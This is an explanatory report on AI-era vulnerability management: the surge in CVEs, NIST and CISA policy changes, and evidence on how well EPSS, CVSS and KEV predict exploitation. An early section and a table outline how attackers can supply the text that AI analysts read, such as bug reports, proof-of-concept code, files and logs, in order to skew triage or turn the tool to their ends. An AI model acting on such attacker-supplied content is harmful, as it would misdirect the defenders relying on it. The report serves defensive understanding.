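# AI in vulnerability management and the manipulation of AI-powered defences

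## Software flaws, patching and where AI comes in

Vulnerability management means finding security flaws in the software an organisation runs, deciding which to repair first, and repairing them before attackers use them. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or running commands on a server. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The usual remedy is a patch, a corrected piece of the software that its maker releases and its users must install. A large organisation runs thousands of programs, nearly all written by others, and has far more known flaws than its staff can fix.

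AI is now used in most of this work. Language models search code for flaws and write fixes, statistical models estimate which flaws attackers will exploit, and AI agents sort alerts about possible attacks. All of these tools depend on their input, and much of it comes from strangers, including bug reports, public code, social media posts and suspicious files. Some of those strangers are attackers, who may want to make a dangerous flaw look harmless, make a harmless one look urgent, or make the tool itself work for them.

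### One flaw, from discovery to repair

For example, a researcher might find a flaw in a remote-access gateway, the device staff use to log in to the office network from home. A malformed request makes the gateway run commands before anyone has typed a password. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer and attaches a proof-of-concept, a short piece of code meant to show that the flaw is exploitable. The manufacturer's engineers reproduce the flaw and write a patch.

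The flaw then gets a public identifier under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The identifier consists of a year and a number, such as CVE-2026-8452, and comes with a short record containing a description, the affected product and some links. Approved organisations, many of them software makers, issue the identifiers and write the records. Every later step depends on these records, which have many authors, some more careful than others.

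A CVE record on its own is hard for a machine to use. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, lists every CVE and has traditionally added a severity score and a standardised list of affected products, a step known as enrichment. A scanner then inventories the organisation's computers and compares the software versions it finds with those known to be vulnerable. If nobody has recorded which versions of the gateway have the flaw, the scanner may well miss it. With that data, it reports each instance of the flaw on a machine as a finding. A single CVE in a common program can produce hundreds of findings in one company.

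The next step is triage, which means sorting findings by whether they are real and how urgent they are. Someone then has to schedule the patch, test it, take the gateway out of service and install it. After that, they need to verify the fix. A second scan can confirm that the version number has changed, and a stricter check is to try the original attack again. If attackers were already using the flaw, someone also has to remove any who got in, because the patch does not do that.

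Patching everything at once takes a lot of labour and can disrupt services. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that a single AI model had found. They also point to outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things. A mistake in ranking flaws can therefore lead to an attack that a patch would have stopped, or to an interruption with no benefit.

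### Scores, lists and decisions

Several labels help with the ranking, and it is easy to mistake one for another because they all seem to measure importance.

The oldest scoring system in common use is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how severe a flaw is in principle from 0 to 10. A formula combines facts such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need a password first, and how much they can read or change afterwards. The gateway flaw would score close to 10. Its usual base score would be the same whether the gateway faced the open internet or sat in a locked test room, and whether or not anyone had ever attacked it. Attackers also target flaws with lower scores. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers recorded attempts to exploit several flaws scored 9.8, one of them from 2017, and a 2023 flaw in a Citrix product scored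 6.1, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up in 2021, lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA (2025) describes it as a "living list". A flaw is either listed or not, and it can be added only after an attack. The listing can also come late. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, keeps a larger list, and its researcher Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation often appears there days, months or even years before CISA lists the same flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) covers future exploitation, using machine learning to estimate each day the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days.

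None of these is a guide to what a team should do next, but SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is meant to be. It is a decision tree in which the team answers a few questions about the flaw and its own situation. The answers lead to an action, such as "track" (monitor it) or "act" (fix it now), rather than a score. Two organisations can use the tree on the same CVE and properly reach different actions, for example because only one has the affected machine on the internet.

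### A hundred thousand records in a year

Sorting vulnerabilities matters more now because the number reported has grown so quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. CVE.ICU, another tracker, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, had predicted 66,000 for the year. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) says the count passed that figure in September.

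Most of the growth is recent. Zero Day Clock had 57,883 records for the first eight months of the year. CVE.ICU's November figure, from eleven weeks later, was about 40,000 higher, though the two trackers may count slightly differently.

Hendrix and Faler date the flood of reported flaws from April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is particularly good at finding them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen quotes, thinks AI search accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". That is an expert's judgement rather than a count. Only 442 CVEs, about half a per cent of the year's total, could be traced to Anthropic's own programme, Glasswing, by 9 November. Cornelißen attributes the rest to many researchers and companies searching code with AI tools.

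Zero Day Clock warns that published records also grew partly because the CVE programme now lets more organisations issue identifiers, but this can hardly explain the whole rise. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations and found about 1,300 in June, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures for Microsoft from Cisco's threat-research unit Talos. Microsoft's monthly releases averaged about 100 advisories before June and reached 1,415 in October, of which attackers had exploited one.

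Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That may be right, since a program contains only so many old mistakes, but someone still has to deal with this month's list of flaws.

### NIST stops enriching everything

A backlog of unenriched records had built up in the NVD from early 2024, and on 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE. NIST (2026) attributes the decision to growth in submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not catch up. The CVE total for 2026 is already more than twice the number enriched in 2025.

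NIST now gives priority for enrichment to flaws with "the greatest potential for widespread impact", which it identifies partly by using a definition of critical software. It has always prioritised flaws in the KEV catalogue. All other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "Lowest Priority" and has not scheduled their enrichment. It has also moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, and NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

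NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already supplied one, a smaller change in the same announcement that may matter as much. When a software maker issues the CVE for its own product, the maker's score may now be the only official one, and a maker has some interest in a low score. NIST also used to re-analyse every enriched record that was later modified, but now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects the data.

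Commercial and automated services are starting to fill the gap. VulnCheck generates SSVC answers automatically. The company Sazabi offers *A free CVE feed for agents*, which merges several public sources and adds summaries written by a language model and labelled as such. NIST says it is also developing automated systems. A security team that ranks flaws with AI may therefore be giving its model text that another model wrote about a record no NIST analyst has looked at.

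### CISA's deadlines

CISA addressed the same difficulty differently, by telling US agencies what they may leave for later. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. It replaces two earlier orders, one of which required agencies to prioritise by CVSS. CISA's stated reason is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out. The deadlines bind agencies from 7 December 2026.

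Under CISA's criteria, how long an agency has to fix a flaw depends on whether the vulnerable machine or system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an adversary can automate every step needed to exploit it, and whether exploiting it gives the adversary partial or total control.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* turns the directive into a usable SSVC tree and supplies the definitions (CERT/CC is a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University). A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate four stages: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and setting it off. Control is total if the exploit lets the attacker direct everything the software does, or discloses all the information on the system. Four questions with two answers each make sixteen cases:

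| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

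Three or four bad answers always mean a three-day deadline. A KEV listing on its own brings a 14-day deadline. The break with CVSS is clearest in the top row, where a flaw that gives an attacker total control of a machine can wait for the next scheduled upgrade if the machine is not publicly exposed, nobody is known to have exploited the flaw and the attack is hard to automate.

ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) compares two very different flaws that CISA added to the catalogue in August 2026. CVE-2026-8452 affects NetScaler gateways, the same sort of device as in the example above. The gateways face the internet, and an attacker needs no login to run code on them. The flaw is in KEV, exposed and automatable, and it gives total control. It therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, with a deadline of three days and a forensic check for signs that someone has already broken in. Inside Privacy,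 a law firm's blog, sets out the timetable in the guidance that accompanies the directive. Within two hours of the KEV listing, the agency should have worked out whether the flaw calls for the forensic check. Within a day, it should have saved the contents of the machine's memory, which are lost when the power goes off, and only then patched. A written report is due by the end of the third day.

The other flaw, CVE-2015-3246, is eleven years old. It is in libuser, a Linux component for managing user accounts, and only an attacker who already has access to the machine can use it. CISA set a two-week deadline for fixing it. The table also gives two weeks for an internal computer, whether or not the flaw gives total control, provided the attack can't be automated. Automation seems unlikely, since the attacker must first break in by another route. On a publicly exposed server, the deadline drops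 to three days, with a forensic check, if the flaw gives total control. Deadlines under BOD 26-04 therefore depend on the machine as well as the flaw, and an agency can lengthen a deadline by taking the machine off the internet.

The scheme seems to reduce the work. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. One agency is a small sample, though, and patching currently takes much longer than three days. CISA officials cite a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubts more than a hundred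 agencies can meet the three-day deadline.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (Wiley Rein, 2026) points out that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers are already using but CISA has not yet listed, or flaws with no patch.

Each agency must work out for itself which of its machines are exposed. The directive states that CISA publishes answers to the other three questions for every CVE, through services such as its Vulnrichment programme, but when Garrity counted in June, he found them for only 45.8% of CVEs. His employer sells the missing answers, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but it is too large to dismiss. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, requires cloud providers to assume that a flaw is automatable unless they have evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP, 2026). In CISA's table, treating a flaw as automatable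 can by itself cut a deadline from 14 days to three.

A single answer can determine whether a team works through the weekend. More and more of these answers come from software that interprets what it reads.

### Where AI does the reading

Much of the public information about these tools comes from the companies that sell them, so it is poor evidence that the tools work. CrowdStrike sells a rating that ranks flaws for repair, an AI agent that explains why an exposure matters, and a system that automates alert triage. *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, by DePinto and Wang at Datadog, describes a connection that lets a customer's own AI agent read, investigate and sort security findings. DefectDojo advertises a tool that writes repairs and submits them as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The customer can approve each change or let the tool run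 on its own.

The two kinds of model used here process input differently. A trained classifier or scoring model converts its input into a fixed set of features and returns a number or a label. A language model processes free text. When it takes in security data and returns a judgement, a summary or an action, it does the job of an analyst and can be called an "AI analyst".

Both depend on data from sources that deserve very different levels of trust. Only CISA can add a flaw to the KEV catalogue, and only the organisation itself, barring a break-in, can edit its list of machines. But anyone with an account can publish a supposed proof-of-concept or post about a new flaw. In the last row of the table below, the attacker is often the main source of the data, because he supplies the suspicious file and sends the web request that is logged.

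| Stage | Type of model | Data it reads | Who can write that data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Language models that search code and run tests; trained flaw detectors | Source code, comments, documentation, outside packages | The project's developers; outside contributors whose changes they accept; authors of the packages |
| Ranking them | Scoring models such as EPSS and vendors' ratings; language models that read descriptions | CVE records, CVSS scores, the KEV catalogue, proof-of-concept code, online posts, the list of the organisation's machines | Issuers of CVEs for the records and many scores; CISA for KEV; anyone for code and posts; the organisation for its list |
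| Confirming that they are real | Language-model agents that try to reproduce the flaw | Bug reports, attached proof-of-concept code, source code, output of the program under test | Anyone who files a report; the project's developers and contributors |
| Repairing them | Language models that write code changes | The report, source code, tests, comments on the issue | The reporter; developers; on open projects, anyone who comments |
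| Watching for attacks | Trained malware and traffic classifiers; AI analysts that read alerts | Files, emails, web requests, logs, alerts built from them | Staff and ordinary users; attackers, who write their own files, messages and requests |

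## What exploitation records show about predicted risk scores

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is easier to check than most tools that rank vulnerabilities. It gives every CVE a new probability of exploitation each day, and the old scores stay in a public archive, so anyone can compare the forecasts with records of later exploitation. Much of the disagreement about EPSS comes from two choices in that comparison: what counts as exploitation and which day's score to use.

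### How EPSS produces a score

FIRST publishes the scores, and Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped to create EPSS, trains the model. Training starts from logs of attempts to exploit particular CVEs. These logs come from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for known attack patterns, and honeypots, which are decoy machines. For any flaw and any past date, the label the model learns to predict is whether a sensor logged an attempt, successful or not, during the next 30 days.

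The model also needs facts about each flaw as they stood on that date, known as features. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the model, which used more than a thousand. Many describe the flaw itself, such as the vendor of the affected product, the flaw's age, its CVSS metrics and keywords in its description. Others record the attention it has attracted, such as links in the CVE record and mentions online, and others cover published exploit code. Members of the public write some of this material, and there is at least one recorded attempt to change a score by planting it. FIRST does not share the underlying data or the source code, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out, so outsiders can test the scores but cannot inspect the model.

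The EPSS model is a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a flaw, such as whether exploit code is public and whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. Each route through the tests ends in a number that raises or lowers the predicted risk. One small tree makes many errors, so EPSS uses a technique called boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. The numbers from all the trees add up to a raw score. A flaw in a remote-access gateway that attackers can exploit without a password would probably score higher for that reason, and higher still once somebody published an exploit.

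Raw scores can rank flaws correctly and still be wrong as probabilities. If 1,000 flaws have a score of 0.10, sensors should log attempts to exploit about 100 of them in the next 30 days. When the real number differs, the developers adjust the scores to match, which is called calibration. Calibration matters most to organisations that use the scores to estimate expected loss.

The trained model then scores every CVE again each day from that day's inputs. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, cite an earlier study in which 677 scores changed on an average day, with rises more than three times as common as falls. They also give a formula for turning the 30-day probability p into a yearly one, 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). If a score stayed at 0.05 all year, the yearly chance of exploitation would be about 46%. They rightly call the assumption of a constant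 score naive, but the calculation is still a useful reason not to treat a low monthly score as "safe".

### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers usually judge a ranking rule by two percentages. Coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of the selected flaws that attackers exploit. Either figure is easy to inflate on its own. For example, a team that selects every flaw gets full coverage but very low efficiency.

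*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) reproduces the best-known comparison, which Jacobs and colleagues based on 6.4 million records of exploitation from 2016 to 2022. The last two columns below convert the percentages into workloads, assuming that attackers exploit 1,000 flaws.

| Rule | Efficiency | Coverage | Exploited flaws caught | Flaws on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
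| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 3.9% | 82.1% | 821 | about 21,050 |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 45.5% | 82.0% | 820 | about 1,800 |
| In CISA's KEV catalogue | 53.2% | 5.9% | 59 | about 110 |

With the CVSS rule, the team catches 821 flaws, which make up 3.9% of its list, so the list has about 21,050 entries (821 ÷ 0.039). The EPSS rule catches nearly the same number with a list less than a tenth as long. This is the main argument for EPSS, and these data support it strongly.

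EPSS looks weaker on other data. Shimizu and Hashimoto took 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023, searched security companies' public reports for any that attackers had exploited, and found 90. The same EPSS cut-off had an efficiency of 4.9% and a coverage of 48.9%, while CVSS covered 90% at an efficiency of 0.5%. Efficiency fell partly because so few flaws were known to be exploited. The EPSS list held roughly 900 flaws, so even if it had included all 90 exploited ones, its efficiency would have been only about 10%. The drop in coverage is harder to excuse, since EPSS missed about half the exploited flaws that security companies thought worth writing about.

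The two sets of records evidently describe different kinds of attack. The KEV catalogue contained 5.9% of the flaws in the sensor data and 86.7% of those in the companies' reports. Sensors log any internet scan that tries a known exploit, whereas a written report more often follows a serious break-in. EPSS is trained on sensor data, and it performs better when it is also tested on sensor data.

Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that, on data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. A perfect ranking would score 1.0 and a random one about 0.025. The announcement does not name the measure, but the description fits the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision and recall are the statistical terms for efficiency and coverage. The curve plots the efficiency of a ranking at each level of coverage, and the area under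 it is roughly the average efficiency. A random ranking has the same efficiency at every level of coverage, equal to the share of all CVEs that attackers exploit. If the measure is the area under this curve, about 2.5% of the 318,000 scored CVEs, or some 8,000, counted as exploited in this test.

The company attributes the 23% improvement to better modelling, calibration and data, and to a better classifier for recognising published exploit code. The gain is large enough to take seriously, but it is an average over every possible cut-off, so a team that uses a single cut-off may see a larger or smaller gain. EPSS scores are free, but the company that trains the model and runs the test also sells support to EPSS users, including more frequent updates and guarantees of a stable version.

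### Scores read after the attack

On Shimizu and Hashimoto's 90 flaws, the KEV catalogue alone beat every other rule on efficiency, at 74.3%, and came close to CVSS on coverage. It even beat the combined rule they propose (a KEV listing or an EPSS of at least 0.088, followed by a CVSS of at least 7.0), which had an efficiency of 9.1% and a coverage of 85.6%. But they used the catalogue as it stood on 30 April 2023, at the end of the 13 months, when CISA had already had time to add many of the flaws that attackers had used, so the result doesn't show how well the catalogue would have performed before the attacks.

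They took the EPSS scores from the same day, so these may reflect hindsight too. After attackers start using a flaw, researchers publish analyses and exploit code, people post about it, and CISA may list it. Some of these signs raise the EPSS score, so someone who looks it up later could mistake a reaction to the news for a prediction. The error can also run the other way, because EPSS covers only the next 30 days. A flaw that attackers used in spring 2022 and then dropped might correctly have a low score a year later.

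A vulnerability's EPSS score can depend heavily on the day it is checked. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, found that CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025, had a score of 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026. The later score may have been an early warning, or it may have followed the first attacks. It came well before the listing, but the catalogue records when CISA added a flaw, not when exploitation began.

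The same doubt applies to IronMiner, a threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hellsten and colleagues, three of whom work at Lockheed Martin, write that it correctly identifies 87.3% of high-threat CVEs in the KEV catalogue. But it is trained to predict whether a CVE appears in that catalogue, and its inputs are signs of active exploitation. One would expect a high figure from a system that recognises exploitation already under way, so this result is poor evidence that IronMiner can predict exploitation before it starts.

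Koscinski and colleagues examined the EPSS scores of all 1,226 CVEs then in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, taking scores from the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024. To avoid hindsight, they discarded every score dated after CISA had listed the flaw. Only 19.9% of the CVEs had reached 0.5 in any monthly reading before they were listed, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. Another 22.4% had no score before listing.

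The study concludes that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool", but its test was severe. Monthly readings miss any rise in the last few weeks, and a score of 0.5 means an even chance of exploitation within 30 days, which is a very high threshold when attackers exploit so few flaws. With a score of 0.035, CVE-2025-68613 was already among the top 5% of recent CVEs. Flaws without a score are a separate problem, because a score attached to a CVE record comes too late if attackers exploit the flaw before the record exists. The study still shows that a team waiting for EPSS to pass 50% would have waited in vain for about four in five of the flaws that CISA eventually listed.

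### A test with a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo asked how many dangerous flaws a patching team with limited time would catch if it could look into only 5% of new CVEs. They took the CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed each one's CVSS and EPSS scores as of 30 days after publication. They removed flaws already in KEV by then and counted how many of the rest CISA added to it during the following 180 days. There were 38,368 CVEs, so the team could look into 1,919 of them to find the 40 that CISA added. Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the exercise for the first quarter of 2026, and again with scores as of seven days after publication.

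| CVEs published | Scores read | Flaws later added to KEV | Caught by CVSS (possible range) | Caught by EPSS (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | Day 7 | 60 | 14 (8 to 21) | 23 (23 to 24) |
| March to December 2025 | Day 30 | 40 | 5 (3 to 9) | 16 (16) |
| January to March 2026 | Day 7 | 16 | 5 (1 to 6) | 6 (6) |
| January to March 2026 | Day 30 | 11 | 4 (1 to 5) | 3 (3) |

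The ranges exist because CVSS scores have only one decimal place, so thousands of flaws share a score. In the 2025 test on day 30, 241 CVEs scored above 9.8, and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8 and tied for the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these places in order of publication, a rule they had fixed beforehand, but another team might use alphabetical order or whatever order its software produces. Depending on the order, CVSS would have caught between three and nine of the 40 flaws. EPSS caught 16, so its lead in 2025 does not depend on the tie-break. In early 2026, either score could come out ahead, depending on how ties are broken.

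The tie-break decided most of the CVSS list. In the first quarter of 2026, every tied flaw that made the list had been published by 11 February. A team following the rule would have had no places left for a flaw scored 9.8 and published in March, and CISA later listed one such flaw.

Neither score did well in absolute terms. In 2025 a team following EPSS would have investigated 120 flaws for each one that later reached the catalogue, and a team following CVSS would have investigated 384. Of the 40 flaws that reached it, 21 were on neither list. Doubling the budget to 10% of all CVEs raised the number caught to 20 for EPSS and nine for CVSS. These figures are far below the 82% coverage in the comparison by Jacobs and colleagues, though the two comparisons measured different things. CISA lists very few flaws, and 92 CVEs from the 2025 group had entered the catalogue by day 30, before the main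 test began. EPSS had no lead in the quickest cases. Of the 22 flaws that CISA listed between day 8 and day 30, each score had picked out ten on day 7.

The CVSS results also depend on who supplied the scores. Organisations other than NIST supplied them for 63% of the CVEs in the 2025 group. When Martinuz and Ceravolo disabled those scores, the CVSS list caught one flaw instead of five in the 2025 group, and none instead of four in the 2026 group. A team that ranks by CVSS therefore relies heavily on the judgement of software makers and other outside scorers, and should record whose score it uses.

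### How far the scores disagree

The CVSS and EPSS lists in the 2025 test shared only 268 of their 1,919 entries. Koscinski and colleagues found similar disagreement among 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. They compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an academic "exploitability index", which applies a neural network to descriptions of flaws. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

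The scores also differ in how much work they create. When Koscinski and colleagues divided each numerical scale into ten equal bands, the top three occupied bands contained four of the 600 flaws for EPSS and more than half for CVSS. CISA had listed 13 of the 600 as exploited. CVSS gave 12 of those at least 7.0, but it scored many other flaws as high. EPSS put nine of the 13 below 0.1 and one above 0.7, and had not yet scored the other three.

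SSVC is hard to compare with the others here because it had an advantage. One of its questions is whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and the scoring team answered it by checking the KEV catalogue, so SSVC's decision tree was almost certain to rate listed flaws as urgent. Its results also depended on how important the affected system was to its owner. With importance set to "medium", the tree put 37 flaws in its top three bands, which Koscinski and colleagues considered the most reasonable workload of any option. With "low" or "high", more than half the flaws ended up in those bands.

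Hellsten and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network attacked in 2015, to see how the choice of score matters in a real network, where an attacker moves from machine to machine. They too found a high degree of disagreement among the scores, and they suggest combining them. Koscinski and colleagues advise against simple averaging because it may only add noise, and would rather teams interpret each score in light of their own systems.

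It seems better not to average the scores, because severity, likelihood and the right course of action are separate questions. Accurate answers to them should often differ, and an average has no clear meaning. Some of the disagreement is inconsistency, though. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users whose ratings of the same flaw varied from person to person, and even when the same person rated it again later.

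### How many flaws attackers exploit, and how soon

Predicted risk scores have to be judged against how often exploitation happens. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 CVEs for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same months, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Many of the 495 were old, and about 30% had been public for more than a year, so the 1.4% is not the chance that a new flaw will be exploited.

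The number of exploited flaws rose 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose 45%. Roughly 200 CVEs came under attack within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI and knew of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%. So far, AI has mostly helped people find flaws that attackers are not known to exploit. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication, and there has been the least time for it to surface for the newest flaws.

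Later counts point the same way but are not interchangeable with this one.

| Counted by | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVEs newly known to be exploited, from dozens of public and private sources | January to June 2026 | 495 |
| Cisco Talos | Additions to CISA's KEV catalogue | To the end of September 2026 | 37% more than a year earlier |
| KBY Technologies | Additions to CISA's KEV catalogue | To 27 November 2026 | 324, against 224 for 2025 |
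| Google | Exploited vulnerabilities in its own tracking | January to August 2026 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

The Talos figure comes from Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026), which compares it with a 105% rise in CVEs. Rosendahl adds that the catalogue had already grown 30% the year before, so 37% is not a big change. A third of the entries concerned CVEs from 2025 or earlier. Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a small company's own tally of the same catalogue, gives a somewhat steeper rise of 45%.

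Google's researchers counted more exploited flaws in eight months than in the whole of the previous year, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting known, patched flaws, rather than to more zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them.

Published figures on the speed of exploitation seem to conflict. VulnCheck's median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from the security company Rapid7, for the third quarter. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) gives another Rapid7 figure, an average of three days for high-severity flaws.

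VulnCheck and Rapid7 can both be right only if they are describing different sets of flaws. In VulnCheck's data, 39% of the 495 flaws were under attack within 31 days of publication, so 71% of them cannot have been under attack within a week. VulnCheck counts every flaw with new evidence of exploitation, including obscure website plugins and bugs from many years ago, and the many old flaws raise the median. Rapid7's three-day figure covers only severe flaws. An organisation with a newly disclosed flaw in an internet-facing product should plan for attacks within days. The 80-day median is a better guide to the rest of the backlog, but times vary widely, and attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication.

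The fall in median age at first exploitation from 120 days to 80 may also overstate how much attackers have sped up. When the number of new CVEs jumps, a larger share of the flaws available to attack are young, so the median can drop even if attackers treat each flaw as they did before. The steady count of about 200 flaws exploited within a month fits that explanation but does not prove it.

### Does EPSS learn from a slower past?

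In April 2026, as AI-found flaws began to accumulate, Anthropic recommended EPSS to teams expecting more findings than they could fix. Critics answered that a model trained on past attacks reflects how quickly attackers used to work. If attackers can now use AI to turn a patch into an exploit within days, the signs that raise an EPSS score, such as published exploit code, may appear too late or not at all.

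Empirical Security thinks Anthropic was right. It argues that teams need some way to choose what to fix, and that severity is a worse guide than EPSS because fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can mean acting on over half of all published CVEs. That is a sound reason to prefer EPSS to CVSS, but it does not answer the complaint about old data. Version 5 comes closer to answering it, because the company changed both the data and the methods.

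The critics are right about how the system worked. EPSS refreshes its inputs daily, but all the scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used, up to the end of April 2026, came from a model version dated 14 March 2025. For more than a year, the model scored new inputs using what it had learned before that date. In May 2026 it scored 0.514, against 0.633 for its successor. That gap is consistent with the older model having become somewhat outdated, but better methods in its successor could also explain it, and the announcement does not separate the two.

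How much this matters depends on what has changed. By VulnCheck's ratio, attackers are exploiting a smaller share of all flaws, so an old model's probabilities might on average be too high. A change in which flaws attackers choose would do more damage, because it would make the model's ranking of flaws less accurate, which recalibration cannot fix.

There is some evidence of that kind of change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Its researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using language models to find flaws by comparing programs before and after a patch. They also describe a flaw in BeyondTrust software, CVE-2026-1731, that one group was exploiting within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. However, Townsend reports that Rapid7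 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. The true share could well be larger, because investigators who find a working exploit usually cannot tell whether AI helped write it.

The direct test of whether EPSS's performance has decayed is inconclusive. On day 30, EPSS caught 40% of the later KEV entries in 2025 and 27% in early 2026, but the second figure is only three flaws out of 11. If the true rate had stayed at 40%, a result this low or lower would still occur by chance about three times in ten. The test also covers only CVEs published before April 2026, when the new models arrived, and does not assess version 5.

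On present evidence, EPSS is a reasonable way to order a long backlog. It was clearly better than CVSS for that purpose in the one large test that compared them fairly. But a low EPSS score is a poor reason to postpone a patch for a newly disclosed flaw in an exposed product, because the score may still be low when exploitation begins.

### Exploitation that nobody records

Every figure above depends on somebody noticing an attack and making it public. The first reports of attacks on VulnCheck's 495 flaws came from 79 sources. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress, was first for 70 flaws, the most of any source, while CISA was first for 19. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, which recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue.

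Studies that use the KEV catalogue as ground truth would count the other 49 as never exploited. If EPSS had flagged one of them, the correct prediction would be scored as a false positive. Efficiency figures from KEV-based tests are therefore probably too low for both CVSS and EPSS. VulnCheck sells exploitation data and gains from showing how much CISA misses, but part of the gap exists because CISA lists a flaw only when there is clear guidance on how to fix or mitigate it.

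The records also depend on where people look. Website content management systems accounted for a third of VulnCheck's additions. They are popular targets, and several companies monitor them commercially. A spy agency that uses a flaw against three ministries may never touch a decoy, and its victims may not discover the attack or may choose not to report it. EPSS is trained on sensor data, so an attack that sensors miss counts as no attack, and similar flaws get lower scores. Hellsten and colleagues note that power-substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores, which they attribute to criminals having little prospect of making money from it. These scores reflect the interests of common attackers, but grid operators also face other kinds of attackers.

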